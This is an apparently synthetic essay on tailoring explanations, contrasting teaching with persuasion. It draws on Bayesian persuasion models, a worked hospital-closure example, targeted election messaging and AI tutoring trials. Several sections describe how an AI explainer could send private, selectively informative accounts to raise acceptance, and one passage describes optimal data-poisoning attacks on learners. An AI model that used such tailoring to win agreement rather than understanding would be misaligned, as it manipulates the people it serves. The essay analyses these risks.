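# Tailoring explanations to the individual, as teaching and as exploitation

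## What it means to fit an explanation to a person

Tailoring an explanation means changing its content, order, wording or tone based on what the explainer knows or has guessed about the listener. Teachers do it when they borrow an example from a pupil's hobby, doctors when they judge how much detail a frightened patient can take in, and political campaigns when they send different messages to different voters. Tailoring can help a listener understand how a decision was made, but it can also lead her to accept a decision she would have rejected if it had been explained more plainly.

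In an invented case, a health authority uses an AI system to plan its hospital services. The system closes a small surgical unit and moves its operations to a larger hospital. Within 30 days of surgery, 3% of the small unit's patients die, compared with 2% at the larger hospital. The move saves £2 million a year but lengthens the average journey from 15 minutes to 40. The system then explains the closure to three people: a retired nurse, a councillor who prizes local community, and an anxious patient who is waiting for an operation.

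The authority could send all three people a generic message, the same page with those figures on it. Or the system could write a separate account for each. The nurse's might discuss whether the two hospitals operate on equally sick patients, because the death rates mean little if they do not. The councillor's might open with the longer journey and how it affects visiting families. The patient's might begin with her own appointment. Even if every line of all three were accurate, that would not settle what purpose each account served.

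### Understanding and agreement

A listener understands the closure when she can say why the authority closed the unit, predict what would have changed the decision, and give the arguments against it. Agreeing only means accepting the closure, which she can do whether or not she understands it. The councillor may know the death rates, see that equal rates would have kept the unit open, and still think that 25 more minutes of travel and the loss of a local institution are too much to accept. The patient may accept the closure with relief because the message was kind, without being able to repeat any of its figures.

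Researchers who study explanations of machine decisions make a similar distinction. In *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, Schneider and Handali (2019) follow Fürnkranz and colleagues in distinguishing comprehensibility, how much an explanation helps a person perform a task, from plausibility, how much she accepts it. An experimenter can measure plausibility by asking her, but has to test her on the task to measure comprehensibility.

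Asking people about an explanation is easier, but their answers can mislead. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a typology of failures in explainable AI, people may believe they understand an explanation better than they do, and they find longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites related findings from psychology. Lombrozo observed that people prefer explanations with one cause to explanations with several, even when the latter are more probable, and Koehler found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim is more likely to be true. An explanation can therefore raise agreement without improving understanding, even before it is tailored to anyone. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) quotes Bilgic and Mooney on product recommendations. They held that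 an explanation should help the user make an informed judgement and should not "sell" her the item.

Tailoring an explanation can affect agreement without affecting understanding. *Tailored Health Communication in a Digital World* (Smit, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants received instructions for breast self-examination in the form they preferred (text, illustrated text or video) and others received them in a randomly assigned form. Matching the form to the preference raised participants' intention to examine themselves but had no effect on how much of the instructions they recalled. In another experiment, readers of a website for cancer patients could choose the form themselves. Older adults paid more attention and recalled more than they did with untailored versions, but younger adults did not. Although intention is not quite agreement and recall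 is only a small part of understanding, measuring intention alone in the self-examination study would have made the matching look successful and missed that it did not improve recall.

### Explaining and justifying

Explaining the closure means describing which figures the system used and how it weighed them to reach that decision, while justifying it means giving reasons that make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, adopts this distinction from Tajouri and colleagues, who developed it from work by Henin and Le Métayer. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction for AI in the public sector, calling the two descriptive and normative explainability.

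An explanation, unlike a justification, is false if it misidentifies the operative reasons, meaning the considerations that in fact helped to produce the decision. Suppose the system would have closed the unit for the £2 million alone, and the death rates, though correct, made no difference. An account that mentions only the death rates would then be a respectable justification but a false explanation. The nurse, relying on it, would wrongly conclude that better results at the small unit would have saved it.

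*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that the decision maker and the person affected may find different justifications useful. One fewer death in every hundred operations may be enough justification for the authority, but the patient wants to know about her own operation, and she can learn only a little about that from an average over everyone who had surgery. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly observes that the information that justifies using an automated decision model on a whole population can be very different from what one person needs to understand and act on the decision about her.

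The councillor's case is harder. She might accept the closure if someone showed her that the savings would keep a clinic open in the town. Even if the system never considered the clinic, it can honestly offer her that argument, so long as it does not present the clinic as the reason the unit closed. The difference matters to a listener who wants to challenge the closure. If the death rates produced the decision, an error in them may be a ground for reversing it, whereas an error in an argument the system composed for her afterwards leaves the decision standing. *Conceptualising Contestability* warns that an explainer could, at least in theory, shape an explanation's content and delivery so that fewer people contest the decision.

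### What tailoring adapts to

Anyone who explains something chooses what to include. Drawing on research in the social sciences, *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) notes that people do not expect to hear the whole chain of causes behind an event. They usually give one or two causes, and their biases influence which ones. The generic page about the surgical unit is also selective, because whoever wrote it left out how long patients wait at the larger hospital. When an explanation is tailored, facts about the listener guide the choice.

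Some of those facts concern what the person knows. The nurse has worked with 30-day death rates, while the patient may need to hear that the figure counts deaths in the month after an operation, in or out of hospital. Others concern what the person values, as with the councillor and her community. Still others concern temperament and bias, such as a tendency to worry or the common error of judging a vivid, specific story more likely than the general description that includes it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* asks whether an explanation system should exploit such limitations or protect people from them. The same knowledge makes both possible. A system that knows one dramatic case will sway the patient can use the case to persuade her or warn her how little it proves.

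A listener's profile is what the explainer records or infers about her. Schneider and Handali identify three properties of an explanation that can be fitted to a profile: its complexity, the choice of information, and the presentation. To illustrate the choice of information, they describe a diagnostic system that can cite thousands of past patients and picks children when it explains a diagnosis to a paediatrician. The profile may come from questions put to the listener or from data the system already holds, and it may contain something as harmless as a preferred format or as sensitive as an IQ score. Smit and colleagues distinguish system-initiated tailoring, in which a computer uses data about the person to adapt the message, from user-initiated tailoring, in which she adapts it herself. They also separate tailoring from targeting, in which the sender fits a single message to a whole subgroup.

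On one view, much of this fitting is already a form of persuasion. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) calls a strategy descriptive if its explanations stay as faithful to the underlying model as their format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that fidelity, often to accommodate the user's preferences, knowledge or characteristics. Simplifying therefore counts as persuasion, and there is a reason for this, since an account that drops a factor misdescribes the decision to some degree. But the scheme classes as persuasive both a plain-language version that lets the patient predict what would have saved the unit and a version meant only to calm her. A complete technical account would count as descriptive even if she could not understand any of it.

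The best-known taxonomy of tailoring comes from Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, who in 2008 reviewed more than 100 studies of tailored health messages. *This Just In…* (2010), a research bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, summarises their review, in which they sorted tailoring into three strategies according to what the message does.

| Strategy | Tactics | What the anxious patient might read |
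|---|---|---|
| Personalization | Naming the recipient; telling her that the text is made for her; setting it in a context that means something to her | "We prepared this for you, as someone waiting for surgery." |
| Feedback | Reporting what the sender knows about her; comparing her with others; passing a judgement on her data | "You told us that you do not drive. Most people on the waiting list do." |
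| Content matching | Choosing material by her knowledge, her expectations about outcomes, her beliefs about social norms, or her confidence and skills | A list of ways to reach the larger hospital without a car |

Personalization in this sense can leave the substance of a message unchanged. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* uses the line "This information is especially designed for you" to show that telling people information is relevant is different from giving them relevant information. A sender can use the line even when it is untrue. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), an AI assistant had a fixed set of arguments about the budget for a fictional flood barrier. It told some participants that it would draw on their background to explain the matter, then put the same arguments into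 analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies.

Hawkins and colleagues built their taxonomy for campaigns whose goal the sender has already chosen. They define tailoring partly by the expectation of "larger intended effects". In the CDC's sample message, the intended effect is that a busy parent who fears injury exercises more, a goal few people would dispute. When a health authority explains its own decision, it could intend the patient to understand the closure or to stop objecting to it. The taxonomy does not distinguish between these goals, and all three strategies can serve either.

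### Plato on souls and speeches

The idea that a speaker should study the listener is very old. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1*, 1914), Socrates reviews what teachers of rhetoric offer, including tearful appeals, indirect praise, and ways to make small things seem great. He compares their pupil to a man whom no physician would accept as a colleague, because he knows which drugs warm the body and which cause vomiting, but not whom to give them to, when, or how much.

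Socrates argues that a real art of speaking starts from the soul. Its teacher describes what the soul is, whether it has one form or many, how it acts and what acts on it. He then classifies souls and speeches, matches them, and explains why a given kind of speech persuades one kind of soul and fails with another. The pupil must then recognise these kinds in living people and learn when to speak and when to keep silent. Content matching has much the same structure, with determinants of behaviour in place of kinds of soul.

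The speaker must also know the truth about his subject. Plato presents the opposing view of Tisias, a teacher of rhetoric, who held that courts care only about what is convincing. Suppose a weak, brave man has beaten and robbed a strong coward. On his view, neither should tell the court what happened. The coward should deny that his attacker was alone, and the attacker should ask how a little man like him could have assaulted such a big one. Socrates answers that a convincing claim persuades because it resembles the truth, so whoever knows the truth is best able to find the resemblance.

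This is a weak defence of honesty, because the same knowledge equips a deceiver. Socrates needs a further reason and gives a religious one. A sensible person, he says, takes on the labour of this art to speak in a way that pleases the gods, and only secondarily to please other people. His conditions thus cover what the speaker knows and whom he means to serve, but not what the listener should come away with. He sums up the method as fit "either for purposes of instruction or of persuasion". The authority's system could know both the matter and the listener, as Socrates demands, and still use that knowledge to quiet the patient.

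The dialogue then turns to writing, which Socrates distrusts partly because it cannot be tailored to the reader. A reader who questions a text gets the same answer every time, and the text reaches people with no interest in it as well as those who understand it. Readers without a teacher come to seem knowledgeable when they are not. He prefers living speech, which "knows to whom it should speak, and before whom to be silent".

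### What changes when an AI system explains

An authority with thousands of people to inform has usually had to rely on writing in Socrates' sense, sending everybody the same letter. Individual conversation was better, but there were never enough staff for it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) observes that language models make individual messages cheap at any scale. Studies disagree on whether such messages persuade better than a strong generic one. The models can also answer questions, which a letter cannot do, and this clearly helps the patient who does not drive or the nurse who wants to know about the mix of cases.

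Such explanations are private, however. At a public meeting, the nurse, the councillor and the patient would all hear a speaker tell one of them that safety had decided the matter and another that money had. The system could do the same in three separate conversations, and nobody would notice unless the three people compared what they had read. Schneider and Handali list fairness among the qualities of a good personalized explanation. They suggest that one possible goal is for everyone to receive explanations of the same quality, but someone who has seen only her own explanation cannot check whether this has happened.

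Yazan and colleagues note that commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now also store information about a user's background and tailor their answers to it. Suppose the patient mentioned in March that she sleeps badly before hospital visits, and in June the system sends her an account of the closure with the death rates near the end. The system may have put them there to spare her a bad night, or because people who read those figures late raise fewer objections. Philosophers disagree about what would make this manipulation. The patient may have forgotten what she said in March, and the letter would look considerate to her in either case.

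## How the same choice of words can aim at understanding or at agreement

To tailor an account, an explainer predicts what this listener would believe after each possible message, then picks the message whose effect it likes best. Two mathematical theories describe that choice. In Bayesian teaching, the explainer wants the listener to believe the right answer, while in Bayesian persuasion it wants her to take a particular action, such as accepting a decision. Both theories assume that she follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

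### Choosing an example

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who knows a rule and picks examples from which a learner has to work it out. Write L(r | e) for the learner's belief in rule r after seeing example e, and T(e | r) for the probability that someone teaching rule r would show example e. The teacher chooses according to

T(e | r) ∝ L(r | e)^α

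where α measures how hard she tries. At zero, she picks at random among the examples that fit the rule. As α grows, she settles on the examples that raise the learner's belief in the rule the most. The learner knows that the teacher means to help, so she asks how likely a teacher of each rule would have been to show this example:

L(r | e) ∝ T(e | r) × prior belief in r

Each formula depends on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would infer, have the teacher choose again based on that, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

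In the hospital case, suppose the authority's system closes units purely to save money. The retired nurse does not know this and thinks three rules are equally likely: the system closes a unit when its death rate is worse, when closing it saves money, or only when both are true. The explainer can tell her about one other unit.

| The other unit | What the system did | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
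| Worse death rate, no saving | Kept it open | Money; both |
| Equal death rate, a saving | Closed it | Money |
| Worse death rate, a saving | Closed it | Deaths; money; both |

A teacher would most often tell the nurse about the unit with the equal death rate, because only the money rule fits it. An explainer who wants the closures to look medical would choose the unit with both a worse death rate and a saving. That example is just as true, but it rules nothing out, so the nurse would still give two chances in three that death rates mattered. If she takes the explainer for a helpful teacher, the figure rises to 72% (with α at 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues use), because someone teaching the money rule would more likely have chosen the other unit. Both explainers use the same facts and the same predictions about her, and differ only in what they want her to believe.

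People infer more from examples when they believe a teacher chose them. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner guesses where the rectangle is. After adjustment for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen their points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. No learner faced a teacher who was trying to mislead, but a learner who draws the tightest rectangle around two points will draw one that is too small if someone deliberately places them close together.

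### Teaching and poisoning

Researchers in machine learning found the same overlap. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) defines machine teaching as the search for the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. In Zhu's general formula, the teacher picks the data that minimise the distance between the learned model and the target plus the effort of supplying the data.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, use the same formula for data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that the learner produces a model the attacker wants. The attacker foresees that the learner will fit its best model to whatever data it receives, and chooses the data accordingly. Mei and Zhu describe "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". One demonstration uses a century of records of how many days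 a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A line fitted to the records slopes downwards, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants it flat or rising. If effort means the total size of the changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters the figure for a single year.

That attacker falsifies records, whereas the explainer who picked the unhelpful hospital unit told the truth, so the equivalence covers the optimisation but not honesty. Mei and Zhu also make what they call a strong assumption, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, and nobody knows a patient that well. Similarly, Shafto and colleagues point out that always choosing the single best example works only if the teacher has the learner's assumptions exactly right, and that a looser choice among good examples is safer.

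### Persuading someone who knows what you want

The nurse misjudged the explainer, and the poisoned algorithm does not account for the tampering with its data. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that persuasion can work without a mistake of this kind.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must by law report the full result. If he runs one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why he chose it, but she now puts the probability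 of guilt at 0.5 for each of these 60 defendants and convicts them all.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to her initial belief of 0.3, and they do, because she is at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. The prosecutor loses nothing in the 40 cases where the judge becomes certain of innocence, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. In general, the highest probability of acceptance a persuader can reach is the prior divided by the listener's threshold, here 0.3/0.5. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence.

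For other cases, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. The height of that curve at the listener's prior belief is the most the sender can get. Full disclosure is best for the sender if the payoff curve is convex (bends upwards everywhere), and silence is best if it is concave.

A teacher can be modelled in the same way, with her payoff being the probability that the listener assigns to the right answer. If the listener assigns probability μ to a claim, the teacher's expected payoff is μ² + (1 − μ)², which is convex, so a teacher with the prosecutor's powers would disclose everything. Changing the quantity to maximise is enough to turn teaching into persuasion, even with the same listener, facts and available messages. The original models also differ in timing, since the prosecutor fixes his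 investigation before he knows the result, while Shafto and colleagues' teacher already knows the answer when she picks her examples.

A persuader may not need to hide anything, either. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides how much a study should reveal to a politician who wants the best policy. If the lobbyist's preferred policy changes enough with the facts, the study that serves him best reveals everything, even if he always wants more than the politician does.

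### One closure, two kinds of listener

Tailoring requires more than one listener, so suppose the health authority wants many people to accept the claim that the move leaves patients better off. Everyone initially gives the claim a probability of 0.3. Half the listeners are relaxed and accept it once their belief reaches 0.5, while the cautious half need 0.75. We can picture the 0.3 as 100 closures that look alike, 30 of which leave patients better off.

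The system can choose among three tests of the claim. A perfect test passes only the 30 good closures. A strict test, which compares death rates after adjusting for patients' ages and illnesses, also passes 10 of the 70 bad ones. A crude test, which adjusts only for age, passes the 30 good closures and 30 bad ones, including those 10. Whichever test the system uses, it reports the result truthfully, and the listener knows how often that test is wrong.

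Full disclosure means telling everyone the result of the perfect test. All listeners accept in the 30 good cases and no others. Average acceptance is therefore 0.30, and wrongful acceptance (the share of all cases in which a listener accepts a false claim) is zero.

If the system must give everyone the same account, it could report the crude test. A pass then means that 30 closures in 60 are good, which is enough for the relaxed listeners but not for the cautious ones. Half the audience accepts in 60 cases, for an average of 0.30, no better than full disclosure. The strict test does better because 30 closures in 40 are good after a pass, a probability of 0.75, and everyone accepts. Average acceptance is 0.40, and 10 of those 40 acceptances are wrong, a rate of 0.10 over all 100 cases. No other single account can beat this. To convince everybody, the system needs three good closures for every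 bad one it lets through, so 30 good closures allow at most 10 bad ones. To convince only the relaxed listeners, it needs one good closure for every bad one, but then half the audience refuses. Mixing the two approaches gives a result between 0.30 and 0.40.

With separate accounts, the system reports the crude test to the relaxed listeners and the strict test to the cautious ones. The relaxed accept in 60 cases and the cautious in 40, so average acceptance is 0.50. This is the highest possible average, because each group's acceptance has reached its limit, which is the prior divided by the group's threshold. Wrongful acceptance is 0.30 among the relaxed and 0.10 among the cautious, or 0.20 on average.

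| What the listeners hear | Average acceptance | Wrongful acceptance | Average belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, to everyone | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Strict test, to everyone | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Crude test to the relaxed, strict test to the cautious | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.775 |
| The same separate accounts, after listeners compare them | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A system built to maximise the last column would report the perfect test to everyone, while one built to maximise acceptance would send different listeners separate accounts. Belief in the right answer is still a poor measure of understanding, because a listener could hold that belief knowing only that the perfect test came out in favour.

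The cautious listeners hear about the strict test whether or not the system tailors, so tailoring harms only the relaxed ones. When everyone gets the same account, it has to satisfy the cautious, so the relaxed benefit from the strict test too and judge the claim correctly in 90 cases out of 100. When the system tailors an account to them, they are right in 70, the same as if they had rejected every closure without listening.

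If the two groups then compare what they heard, acceptance drops from 0.50 back to 0.40. The accounts are nested, meaning that any closure that passes the strict test also passes the crude one. In 40 of the 100 cases both tests pass, belief is 0.75, and everyone accepts. In 20 cases the relaxed listeners heard that the closure passed and the cautious listeners heard that it failed. Everyone now knows the claim is false in these cases, because the strict test never fails a good closure. In the remaining 40 cases both tests fail and nobody accepts. Acceptance could not have stayed above 0.40, because people who pool everything they heard are in the same position as people who received one public account. Without nesting it could fall further. If the 10 bad closures that pass the strict test all failed the crude test, comparison would expose every bad closure and acceptance would drop to 0.30.

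### What the example depends on

Tailoring therefore lets an explainer hold power over even rational listeners without lying to them. The example relies on three assumptions to reach that result, and each can fail.

The system has to commit in advance to a test and to reporting the result. If it could announce a pass whenever it liked, it would always do so, and listeners would learn nothing from the announcement. Their belief would stay at 0.3, and nobody would accept. If it could withhold evidence but not fake it, it would prove the claim whenever the claim was true, listeners would take silence as a sign that the claim was false, and acceptance would be 0.30. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is more plausible than it sounds, since researchers register clinical trials before enrolling anyone and a rating agency chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. They also show that no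 other way of communicating gives the sender more than commitment does, so the acceptance figures in the table are upper limits for rational listeners who know the rule. The theory gives no such limit for a patient who reads a letter from the authority's system, because she has probably never seen the instructions behind it.

The system also has to know each listener's threshold. If it had to ask, a relaxed listener who understood the purpose of the question would claim to be cautious, because the strict test tells her more. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues prove more generally, in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2017), that when a listener chooses between two actions, a sender who adapts its disclosure to what she reports about herself can achieve no more than it could with one rule for everybody. In the hospital example, this puts acceptance back at 0.40. The result does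 not generally extend to listeners with more than two options, as the same economists show in their *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"* (2017). It also does not protect a listener whose threshold the system has inferred from data it already holds, and a system that stores past conversations has a lot of such data.

Finally, the listeners must not share what they were told. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies what happens when they do. In one example, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of whom is very sceptical. The seller's best plan is nested, as in the hospital example. Every buyer gets a favourable advertisement if the product is good, but the sceptic almost never gets one if it is bad. When the product is bad, this plan earns the seller about 0.9 on average. If the sceptic shows the others her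 advertisement, that figure drops to about 0.002, because an unfavourable advertisement proves that the product is bad.

The seller can protect itself, though, by sometimes sending unfavourable advertisements for a good product as well. A single unfavourable advertisement then doesn't prove that the product is bad, and the seller's earnings from a bad product recover to about 0.22. The share of earnings it can guarantee this way roughly halves with every further leak if each extra buyer is worth more than the last, but if each is worth less, the loss grows only in proportion to the number of leaks. A few people comparing letters may therefore catch an explainer who didn't expect it, but they are less of an obstacle to one who planned for it.

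### Public and targeted messages in campaigns

Haghtalab and colleagues build on a model from Arieli and Babichenko's *Private Bayesian persuasion* (2019), in which a sender commits to a rule and gives each listener a separate signal. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016), Dughmi and Xu extend the model to many possible states of the world and find that public and private signals differ sharply in how well they serve the sender.

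Campaigns rarely commit to a disclosure rule, and Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows that they may not have to. In her model, a challenger runs against a status quo policy at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. He knows where his own policy lies, but voters regard every position as equally likely. He may tell them only that his policy lies within some range, but the range must contain the truth. Left voters would like a policy of −0.2 and right voters one of 0.4, and he needs both groups to win.

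He cannot win with public messages, because no shared belief can satisfy both groups. Given the way these voters weigh policies, the left voters support him only if they expect his policy to fall to the left of 0 on average, and the right voters only if they expect it to fall to the right. So he privately tells the left voters whether his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right voters whether it lies between −0.4 and 0.8. A "yes" is just enough to win over each group. Both hear "yes" whenever his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which gives him a 30% chance of winning without telling anyone anything false. If the right voters become more extreme and want 0.5, his chance rises to about 34%, because they are now unhappier with the status quo and will accept a wider range of alternatives.

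The hospital claim was either true or false, and without commitment a vague message about it convinced nobody. Titova's challenger can be vague about a point on a scale, so he can give a range that is both honest and persuasive. Most decisions that people want explained are closer to his case. A closure changes death rates, travel times and budgets by amounts that an explainer can round, give as a range or leave unspecified, and the explainer can choose differently for the councillor and the patient.

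Private messages do not always help the sender. Titova notes that if two evenly matched candidates both advertise with verifiable facts, voters learn everything, whether the messages are public or private. If nobody can check the messages, senders often do better in public, and targeting cannot help the challenger in her model win. Targeting also has no advantage over public messages in some models where a vote must be unanimous. In Titova's model, the challenger's advantage comes entirely from voters not seeing one another's messages, and it disappears if someone publishes them all. These models show what targeting could do to voters who reason perfectly, but only experiments can measure its effect on real voters.

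## Adapting to what the listener already knows

In the models of teaching and persuasion, the explainer already knows what the listener believes, but a real teacher has to find out. She asks a question, works out from the answer what the pupil knows, chooses the next explanation or exercise, checks whether it helped, and revises her estimate. Software can do the same, and researchers have tried such software on thousands of pupils. But pupils mostly learn things that have an agreed right answer. Whether the surgical unit should have closed has no such answer, so an explainer can easily mistake disagreement for ignorance.

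### Estimating what someone knows

Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson published in 1994. It assumes that a pupil either has mastered a skill or has not, and keeps a running probability that she has. Two other numbers allow for misleading answers. The slip rate s is the chance that a pupil who has the skill answers wrongly anyway, and the guess rate g is the chance that a pupil without it answers correctly. If m is the probability of mastery before the answer, Bayes' rule gives

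P(mastery | right answer) = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g]

P(mastery | wrong answer) = ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

If the prior is 0.4, the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2, then 40 of every 100 pupils have the skill, and 36 of those 40 answer correctly. Of the 60 who lack it, 12 guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 right answers come from pupils with the skill, and a right answer raises the estimate to 0.75. Only 4 of the 52 wrong answers come from pupils with the skill, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.08.

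The method then allows for the chance that the pupil learned something from the exercise itself. If that chance is 10%, the 0.75 becomes 0.775 and the 0.08 becomes 0.17. A second right answer raises the first pupil's estimate to about 0.94, so a tutor that moves on at 0.95 would give her another problem.

How much an answer reveals depends on the question. Suppose the health authority's system starts with a probability of 0.4 that the anxious patient understands the closure, and that she answers poorly 10% of the time even if she does. It could ask her any of three questions, whose guess rates are invented for this example.

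| Question | Chance of a good answer if she does not understand | Estimate after a good answer | Estimate after a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What would have kept the unit open?" | 20% | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| "Would equal death rates have kept it open, yes or no?" | 50% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| "Did you understand?" | 80% | 0.43 | 0.25 |

If most people say yes to the last question whether or not they understand, a yes is almost no evidence that they do. Self-ratings were similarly uninformative in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), in which 149 people used a system that flagged toxic online comments and highlighted the words behind each flag. They rated how well they understood the system and took a test on it, and the correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.01. Ratings rose slightly with trust in the system (a correlation of 0.20),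 so an explainer that relied on them would learn a little about whether the listener trusts it and almost nothing about whether she understands.

Even good questions give little evidence if the software records only right and wrong. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built a tutor for teenagers learning to program in Python. Beginners rarely get a program right first time, often because of a slip in syntax, so knowledge tracing would never count any of them as having mastered anything. The tutor instead estimates each pupil's starting level, the highest level she can reach and how fast she learns. A language model reads her attempts and her conversations with a chatbot, and judges how many attempts were serious and whether she wanted an explanation or just the answer. The tutor keeps many guesses about the pupil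 and reweights them after each problem. It then simulates possible sequences of problems and sets the first problem from the best sequence.

### How much adaptation adds to teaching

In a 2011 review of experiments, Kurt VanLehn found that human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, enough to lift an average pupil above nearly four in five of those without a tutor. Software that responded to each step of a pupil's work did almost as well, at 0.76, while software that judged only final answers raised scores by 0.31. But tutors also motivate pupils, correct them and make them practise, and the figures do not show how much of the gain came from fitting lessons to the pupil.

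In a five-month course at ten Taipei high schools, Chung and colleagues gave every pupil the same lessons and the same chatbot and varied only the order of the practice problems. A random half of the pupils worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard, while the program chose problems adaptively for the rest. In an analysis of 770 pupils, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. By a World Bank benchmark, that gain is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, though such conversions differ a lot between school systems.

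Nearly all the gain went to beginners, who improved by 0.215 standard deviations, while pupils who already knew some Python improved by 0.008. Both halves of the class solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive half worked longer on them and had more productive conversations with the chatbot. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for almost the whole effect, but they did not randomise engagement, so they cannot be sure it was the cause. If they are right, a well-chosen problem helps largely by keeping the pupil working. That benefit may not carry over to a letter about a hospital closure, which a patient may read for only a few minutes.

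Help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and other psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Novices learn more from studying a worked solution than from struggling with the problem, but people who know the material do better solving it themselves, because the worked solution makes them process steps they no longer need. Explanations of AI advice may show a milder version of this. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explaining an AI agent's suggestions helped only people who were bad at the game they were playing.

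Fitting lessons to a person's supposed learning style, such as "visual" or "verbal", has no comparable support. In 2008 Harold Pashler and colleagues argued that to support the theory, researchers would have to sort learners by style, randomly assign each to a teaching method, give everyone the same test, and find that the best method for one style was not the best for another. If pictures help visual and verbal learners alike, the teacher should give everybody pictures. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with this design, and several of those contradicted the theory. Their findings are consistent with the breast self-examination experiment that Smit and colleagues describe, in which people who got their preferred format recalled no more than the others.

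Their criterion applies to any tailored explanation. Tailoring is worth the effort only if different listeners do best with different explanations. Otherwise, the sender should find the best explanation and give it to everybody. Chung and colleagues have a little evidence of such differences from a pilot that assigned problem difficulty at random. Harder problems helped students who had programmed before but not those who hadn't, though the analysis covered only 28 students.

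Larger trials have shown that AI tutors can improve learning, but they haven't shown what tailoring contributes. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with about 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The tools included Socratic coaches, exam tutors and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations measured across students, or 0.26 across classes, but ratings in the usual course evaluations did not rise. The instructors fitted many of the tools to a class, which is closer to targeting a group than to tailoring for one person.

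Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, a tutor that finds each pupil's weak areas and adjusts the difficulty of science questions accordingly. After four weeks, English pupils with Medly averaged about 14 marks out of 35, compared with 11.4 for pupils who revised on their own. The effect was 0.33 standard deviations and was not clearly different for disadvantaged pupils. However, 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and Medly's users had practised the same kind of written exam answer that the test required. Their advantage could therefore have come from the practice and marking as much as from the adaptation.

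*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a smaller trial by the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, with 165 pupils in five UK schools. Expert tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted. They approved 76% of the messages with at most a character or two changed, and pupils taught this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The trial is good evidence of how well the model can draft a tutor's messages, but weaker evidence of how it would do without a tutor watching.

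### Doing better with help and worse without it

Help can also raise a pupil's performance without teaching her anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) compares this to cramming, which may produce a high mark the next morning but no lasting knowledge. The best-known case is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils without it, but then 17% worse in an exam that everybody took unaided. Another version of the GPT-4 tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions, largely removed the harm, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes.

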